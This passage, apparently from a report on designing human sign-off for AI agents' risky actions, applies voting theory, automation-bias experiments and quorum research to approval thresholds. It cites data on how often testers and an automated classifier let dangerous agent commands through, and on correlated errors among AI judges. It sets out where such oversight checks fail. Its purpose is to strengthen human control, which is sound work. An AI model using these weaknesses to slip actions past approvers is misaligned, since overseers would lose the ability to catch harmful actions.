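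An organisation therefore needs to know whether its approvers catch more than half of harmful requests before it adopts a majority rule. Many approvers probably do not. Even Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 45% when they saw only a short description, and a majority vote among three such people would catch 42.5%.

### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

The best threshold between one approval and unanimity depends on how much damage is done by approving a harmful request and by refusing a harmless one. Let h be the share of requests that are harmful. Let L be the damage from approving a harmful request, measured in wrong refusals, so L = 100 means that one harmful action does as much damage as refusing 100 harmless requests. Let c be the catch rate and f the false refusal rate.

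Before anyone votes, the odds that a request is harmless are (1 − h) to h. Each approval multiplies those odds by (1 − f)/(1 − c), and each refusal multiplies them by f/c. The action is worth allowing if the final odds are at least L to 1. Solving for the number of approvals gives

k = [ln(L × h/(1 − h)) + n × ln(c/f)] / [ln(c/f) + ln((1 − f)/(1 − c))], rounded up.

A result above n means no number of approvals is enough, and a result of zero or less means the request needs no approval. Sah and Stiglitz use an equivalent condition for companies that choose among investment projects.

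If five people with the volunteers' rates vote on each of the 40 requests a day from the previous section, three of them harmful, then with L = 100 the formula gives (2.09 + 8.37)/2.94 = 3.56, so four of the five must approve. Calculating the loss for every threshold directly gives the same answer.

| Approvals required, of 5 | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Daily cost, in wrong refusals |
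|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | under 0.1% | 225 |
| 2 | 35.0% | 0.2% | 105 |
| 3 | 9.5% | 2.3% | 29 |
| 4 | 1.4% | 15.0% | 10 |
| 5 | 0.1% | 53.5% | 20 |

Nobody can put an exact figure on L, but a rough estimate is enough to pick a threshold. Four approvals remain best for any L between about 19 and 365, three are best from about 1 to 19, and five from 365 to about 6,900. A company therefore only needs to judge whether a mistaken deletion is ten, a hundred or a thousand times as bad as a wrongly refused one.

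With the testers' rates, the same calculation gives a threshold of 5.93 approvals, which a panel of five can't reach. Five approvals from such people raise the odds that a request is harmless from about 12 to 1 to only about 22 to 1, below the 100 to 1 required for this action. The rational rule for this panel is to refuse every request, because its approvals carry too little information to justify a dangerous action. The organisation has to improve the prompts or reduce its approvers' load before any threshold is worth setting.

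Sah and Stiglitz's results give several rules of thumb. The threshold should rise when a larger share of requests is harmful or when a harmful one does more damage. A simple majority is optimal in the special case where approvers are as likely to pass a harmful request as to refuse a harmless one, and allowing a random request would on average do neither good nor harm. The threshold should also rise as the panel grows, but by less than one for each added approver. If the two errors are equally likely, it rises by one for every two approvers added. It should rise faster if approvers are more likely to pass a harmful request than to refuse a harmless one, as most seem to be. The formula above gives an increase of 0.57 per added approver at the volunteers' error rates and 0.93 at the testers', so a panel of click-through approvers should stay close to unanimity whatever its size.

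All this treats approvers as interchangeable. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derive the best rule for a more general setting that includes members of unequal skill. The rule becomes a weighted vote in which each person's approval counts for ln((1 − f)/(1 − c)) in favour and each refusal counts for ln(c/f) against, where c and f are that person's own rates.

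A volunteer's approval has a weight of 1.27 and a tester's has a weight of 0.12, less than a tenth as much. Their refusals have nearly equal weights, at 1.67 and 1.51. Approval from someone who approves almost everything is weak evidence, but a refusal from the same person is a serious warning. The exact weight depends on the assumed 3%, though the reasoning holds whenever false refusals are rare. This is a reason to set a low rejection quorum for dangerous actions, even on a panel with a modest approval threshold.

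### Approvers who miss the same things

The calculations so far assume that approvers make mistakes independently. In practice, a command that looks routine to one person will probably look routine to the next. We can use Anthropic's published counts to measure how much this matters for one pairing, a person and an automated check. The totals imply this breakdown of the 1,053 dangerous commands.

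| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, or 5%. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about sixteen, or 13.6%. Requiring both to approve a command would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, compared with 90.5% if their mistakes had been unrelated. Six is a small number, and the testers' true catch rate on such commands could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%, but if the mistakes were unrelated, a shortfall this large would arise by chance only about once in 200 trials.

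The extra person helps least on the commands the organisation added them to check. Adding auto mode to a tester helps much more, raising the catch rate from 13.6% to 89.6%. The value of a second check depends on how much it catches that the first one misses, which can't be worked out from their individual catch rates.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model this with a shared factor. Each member's judgement is part common and part individual, and a correlation ρ between 0 and 1 measures how large the common part is. More members average out the individual part, but they cannot touch the common one. For a majority of voters who are each right with probability p, the error never falls below

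Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

however many people vote, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each voter is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, an infinitely large majority is still wrong 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter and zero under Condorcet's assumptions.

Correlation between approvers' decisions also makes unanimity less effective. In the same model with ρ = 0.5, if each approver catches 13.6% of harmful requests, requiring five people to all approve catches 37% of them, compared with 52% if their decisions were independent. With nine people, the figure drops from 73% to 47%. False refusals with nine approvers also fall, from 24% to 16%, because refusals cluster on the same requests.

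The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption about people, but Li and Hai measured the correlation for AI models. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models that checked facts, mathematical solutions, code and the truthfulness of answers. Pairs of open-weight models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. Repeated answers from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00, so asking one model three times and taking the majority gained almost nothing.

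Other researchers express the loss as a number of effective votes, n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is here the plain correlation between judges' errors. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel of AI judges to check product data, found an average correlation of 0.36 among 21 judges, making them worth about 2.6 independent ones. The formula has a ceiling of 1/ρ, so adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that panel above 2.8. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were worth about two independent ones. *SynthAVE*'s panel still did better than any single judge in it, and the paper attributes this to a handful of distinct error profiles. Judges from the same model family were much more alike than judges from different families.

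This suggests choosing approvers who differ in what they know or see. A database administrator and the account manager whose customers are in the database will probably overlook different things, while two administrators from the same team may overlook the same things. The software could also give approvers different material, so that one person checks the exact command and another checks where the data came from. No experiment here has tested that on people approving agents' actions, and approvers who see only part of the information may refuse harmless requests more often.

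Correlation between approvers matters less when choosing the threshold itself. Li and Hai compared rules on held-out cases, where a simple majority had an average loss of 60.25. Choosing the threshold by the costs of the errors, while treating the judges as independent, cut the loss to 52.50. Modelling the correlations as well cut it to 50.77. More than four fifths of the improvement therefore came from the cost calculation, which needs no data on pairs of approvers.

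There is an exception when approvers' errors are more closely linked on harmful requests than on harmless ones. A unanimous approval can then be weaker evidence of safety than a divided one, because whatever deceived one person deceived them all. *When Consensus Acquits* makes a related argument about courts whose judges may have been captured, using the example of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court in which a unanimous vote to convict led to acquittal. That rule would make no sense for sign-off, because most unanimous approvals are for harmless routine work. But unanimous approval of a request that should have been controversial is a reason to check whether the approvers all relied on the same description.

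### How sharing a task reduces effort

Approvers can also fail together because each relies on the other. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). In it, 144 students operated a flight simulator, 48 alone and 96 in crews of two. An automated aid announced most of the events they had to respond to, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that their instruments could not.

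On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Crews of two did no better than individuals on either measure. Neither telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions nor putting the word "Verify" on the screen beside each one helped. Training that explained the two kinds of error lowered the number of wrong instructions followed to 2.59, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but made no difference to missed events.

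The co-pilot was not quite a second approver, because only the pilot could press the buttons and the co-pilot also had multiplication problems to solve. In sign-off, both people usually have a vote, so this experiment may overstate the problem.

*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) is a closer comparison. In two experiments, people monitored and cross-checked an automated process alone or with a partner. Those who had a partner and expected only the team's result to count made fewer cross-checks and found 25% fewer failures than people working alone. Even when the researchers combined both partners' detections, the pairs did no better than one person. Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting in less effort when a group shares the responsibility.

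The effect seems too large for loafing alone to explain. If each partner finds 25% fewer failures but they miss failures independently, the pair should still find more than a person working alone, unless that person already finds about 89% of all failures. So either the people who worked alone were very good or the partners missed many of the same failures.

A third group in those experiments also worked in pairs but expected individual feedback afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone, and having a second person helped again. Individual feedback is the best-supported remedy, and it is easy to provide. An organisation can record each approver's answers separately and tell each person which harmful requests they approved.

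Separate and blind review should help for the same reason. Each approver answers without seeing whether anyone else has approved, so nobody can rely on an earlier answer. The evidence for this is less direct. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted simultaneously with juries that voted one after another, and found that people behaved significantly differently.

Asking people in sequence saves some work. Sah and Stiglitz call an organisation a hierarchy if a project goes to the next person only after the previous one has approved it. Everyone must still approve, as with unanimity, but after a refusal nobody further up has to review the project. With two approvers at the volunteers' rates, 40 requests take about 72 reviews instead of 80. That saving is small, given that the second person always knows the first has said yes and that every approved request takes longer.

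The same danger arises when a person reviews actions after an automated check. In another of Skitka's experiments, people with an automated aid missed an average of 2.44 of six events that the aid failed to announce, while people with no aid missed 0.18 of the same six. Those who felt that the aid had relieved them of responsibility made more errors. The testers in Anthropic's trial answered ordinary permission prompts that no classifier had screened. If they had known that a classifier was screening the prompts first, they might have caught even fewer than six of the 116.

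### When approvers reason about the other votes

Rules that require everyone to approve have a subtler problem, which arises even if approvers are attentive and want the right outcome. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) analysed it in *Convicting the Innocent* for juries that must be unanimous to convict. An approver with doubts might reason that refusing changes the result only if everyone else approves, because otherwise the request fails anyway. But if everyone else approves, they presumably saw nothing wrong, so the doubt is probably mistaken, and the approver approves. If everyone reasons this way, an approval no longer shows that the approver saw nothing wrong, although each of them relied on that assumption.

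The effect can be calculated. Suppose half of all requests are harmful, the two errors are equally bad, and each approver privately forms an impression that is right 70% of the time. Let s be the probability that someone with a bad impression approves regardless. The others then approve a harmless request with probability 0.7 + 0.3s and a harmful one with probability 0.3 + 0.7s. In equilibrium, a doubtful approver must be indifferent between the two answers, which requires

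(0.3/0.7) × [(0.7 + 0.3s)/(0.3 + 0.7s)]^(n − 1) = 1.

For three approvers s is 31%, and for six it is 65%.

| Rule and behaviour | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3, everyone votes on their own impression | 2.7% | 65.7% |
| 3 of 3, strategic voting | 14.1% | 49.9% |
| 6 of 6, everyone votes on their own impression | 0.1% | 88.2% |
| 6 of 6, strategic voting | 18.6% | 48.5% |
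| 4 of 6, everyone votes on their own impression | 7.0% | 25.6% |

When approvers vote strategically, requiring all six to agree lets through more harmful requests than requiring all three to agree in a group of three. It also produces more wrongful approvals and more wrongful rejections than requiring four out of six. Feddersen and Pesendorfer prove that this can happen in general, and that the probability of convicting an innocent defendant can rise with jury size.

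Ten years earlier, Sah and Stiglitz had reached a more comfortable conclusion: voting on one's own evidence is the best choice for every committee member, provided that each is more likely than not to be right about good projects and about bad ones. But members in their model could only follow their evidence or vote against it. Feddersen and Pesendorfer added the option of ignoring it, which is tempting for an approver who has doubts but doesn't want to hold everybody up.

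*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in the laboratory. Under unanimity, many participants voted to convict even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. But contrary to the prediction, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. People vote somewhat erratically, and under unanimity a single erratic vote to acquit is enough to block a conviction. Once the researchers added such errors to the model, it accounted for both the individual votes and the verdicts.

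The theory also depends on how the group works. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real juries, communication among jurors and the possibility of a mistrial. With either one, under certain general conditions, jurors do best to vote on their own evidence, and unanimity then produces fewer errors than any other rule. Sign-off can have both features, since approvers can discuss a request, and a split vote can return it for changes or escalate it to someone more senior instead of ending it.

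An organisation can combine blind review with discussion by collecting a blind vote first and opening a discussion only if the answers differ. The first vote records what each person saw independently, and the discussion lets the one person with a doubt explain it before a second vote.

The laboratory result is reassuring enough for small panels to keep requiring unanimity for dangerous actions. The theory gives more reason to worry about large panels, where each person has more colleagues to defer to. Few approvers will work through the algebra, but they can arrive at the same approval simply by assuming that the others must have checked. Instructions can address this by asking approvers to report what they found, whatever they expect the others to do.

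### The two-person check in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Its fifth paragraph covers remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces on camera footage with a database. Whoever uses such a system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

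This is a threshold of two with no upper limit on the pool. If a deployer (the organisation using the system) assigns exactly two people, both must confirm. If it assigns five and acts on any two confirmations, it may satisfy the wording while letting through far more false matches, because each false match has more chances to get two confirmations. A careful deployer would fix the panel at two, or treat any refusal as blocking the match.

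The word "separately" is the most valuable part of the rule because it points towards independent review. But both people are checking a match that the same system proposed, so they are still likely to share an error. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A stronger procedure would show each reviewer several candidate faces without marking the system's top match.

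*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that the Act divides responsibility for making the check work. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, and the deployer must assign people with the right skills. Over-reliance arises among the deployer's staff who do the checking, but the Act gives the provider the duty to make them aware of it. Staff might therefore not get the training that reduced errors in Skitka's experiment unless the deployer provides it voluntarily.

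Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these obligations were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for this class of systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a deployer should check the consolidated text for the current date.

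## Choosing between a turnout requirement and a minimum number of approvals

The calculations in the previous section assume that every approver answers. In practice, some are busy, on leave or undecided, and an organisation may not want two or three people to decide for a panel of nine. It can prevent this with a participation quorum, which counts both approvals and rejections, or an approval quorum, which counts only approvals. The two give an approver who opposes the action different reasons to answer.

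### How a participation quorum rewards absence

Suppose a panel of nine decides by a majority of the votes cast, with a participation quorum of five. Four members want to allow an action, three oppose it and two are away. If all three opponents vote, the action passes by four votes to three. If all three abstain, only four people have voted, so the quorum is not met and the action fails. This gives the opponents a reason for strategic abstention, but it works only if all three abstain. If one of them votes no, the quorum is met and the action passes by four to one.

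The same tactic can backfire. Suppose the quorum is four, with four members in favour and five against. The opponents would win a full vote by five to four. But if they expect only three approvals and all stay away to void the vote, the four approvals meet the quorum and the action goes ahead. Even two absences among the opponents would let it pass, by four votes to three.

| Views on the panel | Rule | Opponents refuse | Opponents stay away |
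|---|---|---|---|
| 4 for, 3 against | Participation quorum of 5 | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| 4 for, 5 against | Participation quorum of 4 | Blocked | Goes ahead |
| 4 for, 3 against | Approval quorum of 5 | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 for, 3 against | Approval quorum of 4 | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| 4 for, 5 against | Approval quorum of 4 | Blocked | Goes ahead |

As the last row shows, an approval quorum doesn't protect opponents who fail to answer. But it gives opponents no reason to stay away, because one more refusal either blocks the action or changes nothing.

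Under a participation quorum, one more refusal can either block an action or let it through. If the panel has reached the quorum and approvals lead by exactly one, the refusal creates a tie and blocks the action. If the panel is one vote short of the quorum and approvals lead by at least two, the refusal completes the quorum and the action passes. With nine approvers and a quorum of five, a refusal blocks the action when the others have voted 3–2 or 4–3 in favor, and lets it through when they have voted 4–0 or 3–1 in favor.

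How often each of these happens depends on how many colleagues answer. The next table gives the chances for one opponent, assuming the other eight act independently.

| Each colleague approves / refuses / does not answer | My refusal blocks the action | My refusal lets it through |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 30% / 10% | 10.9% | 0.3% |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 40% / 20% / 40% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
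| 40% / 0% / 60% | 0% | 23.2% |

On a panel where nearly everyone answers, opponents do clearly better by refusing. When four in ten don't answer, staying away is slightly better. In the last row, where all the other opponents have stayed away, an opponent who refuses can only hurt their own side. Each opponent who stays away therefore gives the next one more reason to do the same.

### A theorem in favour of approval quorums

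Maniquet and Morelli (2013) work out the general case for large electorates in *Approval quorums dominate participation quorums*. They assume that voting takes no effort or money. Some citizens prefer a reform, some prefer the status quo, and the rest are indifferent and do not vote. Everyone knows the average size of each group, but the number who get to vote is random, so nobody can be sure their own vote won't matter.

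Let A be the number of votes for the reform, B the number against it from everybody else, and Q the participation quorum. For a supporter of the status quo, the gain from voting instead of abstaining is proportional to

P(B = A − 1 and A + B ≥ Q) − P(B < A − 1 and A + B = Q − 1).

The first term is the chance that a vote against the reform defeats it by creating a tie, and the second is the chance that the vote helps the reform by completing the quorum. If every other supporter of the status quo abstains, B is zero. The first term is then also zero, because a single vote for the reform cannot reach a quorum of two or more. The second term is the probability that exactly Q − 1 people vote for the reform, which is small but positive, so the remaining supporter of the status quo does best to abstain too. General abstention by one side is therefore always an equilibrium, meaning that no individual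 gains by departing from it, whatever the sizes of the two groups.

A turnout requirement can produce two kinds of mistake when opponents abstain to void the vote. If the quorum is 50% of the electorate, with 40% for the reform and 30% against, abstention keeps the status quo although more people want the change. This tactic is familiar from national referendums. If the quorum is 30%, with 35% for the reform and 45% against, abstention can let the reform pass although more people oppose it. Maniquet and Morelli consider this second mistake unlikely when supporters far exceed the quorum, but very plausible when they only just exceed it, because opponents may still hope to void the vote.

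Under an approval quorum, voting never hurts a voter's own side, so everyone who has a preference votes. Suppose a designer values participation for its own sake, and wants the reform to pass when its supporters outnumber its opponents and the two groups together make up at least a share q of the electorate. Maniquet and Morelli prove that an approval quorum of q gives this designer the right result for a larger set of electorates than a participation quorum of q does, although the participation quorum looks like the natural choice.

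The proof compares the rules on three kinds of electorate:

- If supporters outnumber opponents but fall short of q by themselves, while both groups together exceed q, the designer wants the reform. An approval quorum always blocks it, and a participation quorum blocks it if opponents abstain.
- If opponents outnumber supporters, and supporters exceed q by themselves, the designer wants the status quo. An approval quorum always delivers it, while a participation quorum fails if opponents abstain.
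- In every other electorate, both rules give the right result.

The approval quorum's advantage comes entirely from the second kind of electorate. For the first kind, the two rules are equally bad under the theorem's demanding standard, which counts a rule as successful only if every equilibrium gives the right result. But for some electorates of the first kind, a participation quorum also has an equilibrium in which opponents vote honestly and lose, while an approval quorum has none. For those electorates, a designer who trusts opponents to vote could reasonably prefer the participation quorum. Maniquet and Morelli grant only that, for the second kind of electorate, a designer satisfied with one good equilibrium could accept a participation quorum, and they still recommend the approval quorum overall.

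The theorem also extends to voters who share a goal but don't know whether the reform serves it. This case is closer to sign-off, where approvers mostly agree that harmful actions should fail but disagree about which ones are harmful. Suppose the quorum is 20%, and 22% of the electorate support the reform whether it is good or bad. Another 45% would support it only if it is good, but only one in nine of them knows whether it is. Under a participation quorum, there is an equilibrium in which those who know the reform is bad abstain, hoping low turnout will void the vote, and the uninformed abstain too. The bad reform then passes on the votes of the 22%.

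In this model, a large electorate always gets the right answer under an approval quorum, but the equilibrium requires uninformed voters to randomize. In one example with a quorum of 20%, each uninformed voter supports the reform with a probability of one in five and otherwise abstains. The reform then gets 23% if it is good and 18% if it is bad, so it passes only if it is good. Nobody on a panel of nine will randomize their vote this way. The useful part of the extension is its warning that a participation quorum gives the people who know most about a danger a reason to say nothing.

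### Comparing rules of equal strictness

The theorem compares the two quorums at the same number, so the approval quorum is the stricter rule. With nine approvers, a participation quorum of five lets an action through with three approvals and two refusals, while an approval quorum of five needs five approvals. The approval quorum's advantage in the theorem also disappears at five. If five of nine people support an action, opponents cannot outnumber them, so the second kind of electorate does not exist. Maniquet and Morelli note that neither rule is better once the quorum reaches half.

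A designer who wants to replace a participation quorum without making approval harder needs a lower number. On a panel of nine, the closest match for a participation quorum of five is an approval quorum of four. Of the 55 possible combinations of approvals and refusals, each rule allows 19, and they disagree about only two:

| Approvals and refusals | Participation quorum of 5 | Approval quorum of 4 |
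|---|---|---|
| 3 approvals, 2 refusals | Goes ahead | Blocked |
| 4 approvals, no refusals | Blocked | Goes ahead |

It is hard to think of an action for which the participation quorum gets these two cases the right way round. A higher quorum makes the problem worse. A quorum of seven, as in one of the opening example's rules, blocks an action with six approvals and no refusals but allows one with four approvals and three refusals.

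This comparison holds even if nobody votes or stays away strategically. Under a participation quorum, a vote against the action still counts towards the required turnout, so it can help the action go ahead.

### When answering takes effort

The assumption that voting takes no effort matters more. Reading a request carefully takes half a minute or longer, and an approver with other work may skip it if their vote seems unlikely to change the outcome. Maniquet and Morelli argue that this effort doesn't change their conclusion, since it only makes abstention more attractive in general. Vorobyev, Valei and Matveenko (2023) disagree in *Approval vs. Participation Quorums*. They build a model in which voting takes the same effort for everyone, and solve it for small groups, including groups of seven and ten, about the size of an approval panel.

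They find two main types of stable equilibrium. In one, supporters of the status quo stay away and only the challengers vote. Every vote is then a vote for change, so a participation quorum and an approval quorum of the same size produce identical results. In the other, both sides vote. The two rules can then differ, but only when voting takes little effort and one side is moderately larger than the other, and even then the differences in turnout, results and welfare are small.

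The effort of voting can reverse the usual advice about turnout. With ten voters of evenly divided opinion and a quorum of three, both rules have an equilibrium in which both sides vote if the effort of voting equals 13% of what a person gains from winning. At 15%, only the participation quorum has one. Under an approval quorum, a refusal is useful only if approvals alone reach the quorum, which happens less often, so opponents stop voting at a lower level of effort. They abstain because voting isn't worth the effort, whereas under a participation quorum they may abstain because their votes would help the other side reach the quorum.

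Vorobyev and colleagues recommend either an approval quorum close to half the voters or no quorum at all, because these rules limit the damage to welfare when the designer doesn't know how much support future proposals will have. On a panel of nine, an approval quorum of five is a threshold of five approvals, the M-of-N rule that AWS uses. Refusals don't affect the count, so opponents can skip voting. This is efficient in a model where a vote only expresses a preference, but on a real panel the person who saw the problem may never mention it, and the others may approve without hearing about it.

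### When someone mobilises the voters

*Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (Herrera and Mattozzi, 2010) models two parties that spend money to bring their own supporters to the polls. Individuals make no calculation of their own and vote only if their party makes enough effort. Neither party knows in advance how many voters are on its side. A participation quorum lets the party defending the status quo spend nothing, mobilise nobody and hope that turnout falls short.

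In the worked example, winning is worth 4 units to each party, and a party that spends x gets a share 1 − e^(−x) of its supporters to vote.

| Participation quorum | Spending against reform | Spending for reform | Expected turnout | Chance that reform passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 16% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 0 | 0.96 | 31% | 59% |
| 40% | 0 | 1.19 | 35% | 43% |
| Above 49% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

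With a quorum of 40%, expected turnout is 35%, compared with 50% without a quorum. Herrera and Mattozzi call this the quorum paradox. They calculate that a designer can avoid it only by setting the quorum at less than half the desired turnout. In this example, a designer who wants 40% turnout should require only 12%. In the row for 25%, the reform is more likely to pass than without a quorum, because its opponents have stopped campaigning while its supporters campaign harder. This contradicts the common belief that a quorum always protects the status quo.

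Herrera and Mattozzi add that their analysis also applies to approval quorums. This is probably because, as in Vorobyev and colleagues' model, all the votes are for reform once the defenders of the status quo mobilise nobody, so both quorums count the same votes. Maniquet and Morelli accept this result and attribute the disagreement to the choice of model. The two quorums differ in the effect one person's vote can have, and a model in which parties move whole blocks of voters cannot capture that difference.

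A panel of nine named approvers who each decide for themselves is closer to the individual model, while a large pool in which team leaders tell their staff how to answer is closer to the party model. In the large pool, an approval quorum won't by itself get opponents to respond. Sign-off also differs from the party model because the requester has every reason to chase approvals, but often nobody has the job of chasing refusals.

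### Weighted votes with a default

Both quorums belong to a family of rules that switch abruptly at a fixed number. Grüner and Tröger (2018), in *Linear Voting Rules*, ask which rule would be best if a designer could choose any rule at all, given that voting is voluntary and costs something. The answer is always a linear rule, which gives each approval a weight, gives each refusal another weight, and lets the action go ahead if

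(weight of an approval × approvals) − (weight of a refusal × refusals) > T.

T is a fixed number that sets how strongly the rule favours the default outcome. On a plot of approvals against refusals, a straight line separates the counts that pass from those that fail. A quorum rule puts a corner in that line, and Grüner and Tröger prove that this makes the rule worse than the best linear rule unless one side abstains completely. For example, an approval quorum of four blocks an action with three approvals and no refusals but allows one with four approvals and three refusals.

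Their example with fifteen voters shows where T comes from. Each voter gains 54 from a reform with probability 30%, loses 66 with probability 20%, and loses 6 with probability 50%. Voting costs 1. Those with much at stake vote, and those who would lose only 6 stay at home. With a approvals and r refusals, the total benefit of the reform is

54a − 66r − 6(15 − a − r) = 60a − 60r − 90,

which is positive when approvals exceed refusals by more than 1.5. The best rule therefore requires at least two more approvals than refusals. The margin is there because the people who stayed silent were, on average, slightly against.

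Grüner and Tröger treat votes as expressions of interest, whereas an approver's vote is mainly evidence about whether an action is harmful. The evidence-based reasoning in the previous section nevertheless leads to a rule of the same form. With the weights of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 1.27 for an approval and 1.67 for a refusal, and the same costs and share of harmful requests as in that section, T is 2.09. For a panel of nine this gives the following minimums:

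| Refusals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 or more | More than the panel has left |

This rule needs no separate quorum because the first row already sets a minimum number of approvals and the last row works as a rejection quorum of four. An organisation can program the table into its software instead of the formula, which also makes the rule easier to explain to approvers.

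The numbers assume that approvers judge independently and that absences are unrelated to the request, but a real panel may violate either assumption. If people with doubts tend to put off answering, silence is evidence of harm and T should be higher, as in the fifteen-voter example. Two approvals are also enough only because the volunteers were fairly accurate. With the rates of the testers in Anthropic's trial, nine approvals and no refusals would reach only about half of the required 2.09.

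### What people did in the laboratory

The theories disagree partly because a participation quorum permits several equilibria, and mathematics alone cannot determine which one a group will settle into. Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg (2019), in *What are the best quorum rules?*, tested this with 216 students at the University of Heidelberg, divided into 24 fixed groups of nine. Each group voted 48 times, in some rounds without a quorum and in others with one. Eight groups had a participation quorum of four, eight had an approval quorum of three, and eight had a rejection quorum of four.

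At the start of each round, the computer assigned each student to the side of change or the status quo. The students knew their own side and the odds, but not how the others had been assigned. They then stated the most they would pay to vote, from 0 to 100 points, and the computer drew a random cost in the same range. If the cost was no higher than the stated amount, the student paid it and voted. Being on the winning side earned 425 points. Voting earned an extra 25 whatever the result, to represent the sense of duty that leads some people to vote regardless of their influence.

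The participation quorum kept many supporters of the status quo at home, as the next table shows.

| Expected split, against and for change | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 66% voted | 39% | 58% | 63% |
| 5 and 4 | 67% | 40% | 64% | 68% |
| 4 and 5 | 46% | 25% | 43% | 61% |
| 3 and 6 | 31% | 20% | 31% | 43% |

The approval quorum made a clear difference only in the first row, where opponents could reasonably expect the other side to fall short. Under the rejection quorum, opponents who expected to be outnumbered voted more often, because four refusals were enough for them to win. The participation quorum raised the voting rate of supporters of change in most cases, for instance from 46% to 57% when they expected to be narrowly outnumbered. The rejection quorum lowered their rate, which fell in the closest contests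 from 46% to 35% and from 67% to 53%.

Aguiar-Conraria and colleagues then used these voting rates to calculate the status quo's chance of winning for each actual split of the nine. The quorum columns show the change in that chance, in percentage points.

| Actual split, against and for change | No quorum | Participation quorum | Approval quorum | Rejection quorum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 3 | 89% | −5 | +4 | +7 |
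| 5 and 4 | 66% | −5 | +4 | +15 |
| 4 and 5 | 34% | +4 | +4 | +18 |
| 3 and 6 | 11% | +11 | +4 | +9 |

The participation quorum helped the smaller side every time. When six of the nine wanted change, the quorum raised the chance that the change would fail from 11% to 22%. When six opposed change, it raised the chance that the change would happen anyway from 11% to 16%. In the first two rows, the quorum made an action that most of the panel opposed more likely to go ahead, which is worrying for an organisation that adopts a quorum as protection against dangerous actions.

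The approval quorum moved every result slightly towards the status quo, and the rejection quorum moved them much further, especially in close contests. Part of that larger effect comes from the rule itself, which lets four opponents who all vote beat five supporters, and part comes from changes in who voted. There is good reason to accept this bias in sign-off, because a refusal from someone who rarely refuses is strong evidence.

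These results also bear on the claim that the two common quorums are nearly equivalent. The participation quorum of four and the approval quorum of three were about equally strict. They treat only two counts differently: change wins with three votes to none only under the approval quorum, and has an even chance at two votes each only under the participation quorum. Vorobyev and colleagues may be right that the possible equilibria look similar, but opponents' voting rates in these groups differed by up to 24 points between the two rules.

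### Why an earlier experiment found boycotts under both quorums

An earlier paper by the same researchers was less favourable to approval quorums. *Experimental evidence that quorum rules discourage turnout and promote election boycotts* (Aguiar-Conraria, Magalhães and Vanberg, 2015) found that participation and approval quorums both lowered turnout and made boycotts by supporters of the status quo far more likely, although the effect was larger under the participation quorum.

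The later study attributes the change to the 25-point reward for voting. In the earlier design, nobody gained anything from voting except the chance to affect the result. Without the reward, the model has five equilibria under either quorum, including some in which one side does not vote at all. If opponents expect the supporters of change to fall short of the approval quorum, they have no reason to pay to vote, and supporters who expect to fall short don't vote either. With the reward, about a quarter of the students gain by voting whatever they expect. There are then always some votes for change, so the quorum is always within reach and opponents have a reason to vote again. This removes the boycott equilibria under the approval quorum and leaves a single equilibrium, while the participation quorum still has three, including one in which opponents stay away.

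In the later experiment, only the participation quorum significantly increased the number of students who refused to pay anything to vote. The explanation is convincing, but it rests on comparing two separate experiments rather than groups randomly assigned to play with or without the reward. The explanation also implies that an approval quorum works well only if some people answer out of duty. On a panel where nobody feels obliged to answer, the earlier results may be the better guide.

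### How high a quorum has to be to cause trouble

The Heidelberg groups faced only one level of each quorum. *A Referendum Experiment with Participation Quorums* (Hizen, 2015) varied the level, with 78 students in Japan voting in groups of thirteen over 20 rounds. The computer placed each student in group A with a probability of 51% or 60%, depending on the session, and otherwise in group B. Students on the winning side earned 200 yen each, and those on the losing side earned nothing. If turnout fell short of the quorum, everyone earned 100 yen. Voting cost nothing, so a student's only strategic reason to abstain was to keep turnout below the quorum.

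When the quorum was five or lower, most people in both groups voted. When it was seven of the thirteen people, turnout in the expected minority fell from 70–90% to 10–30% in the sessions with the 60% chance. Of the 48 votes with a quorum of nine or more, 41 were invalid, compared with 2 of the 72 votes with a lower quorum.

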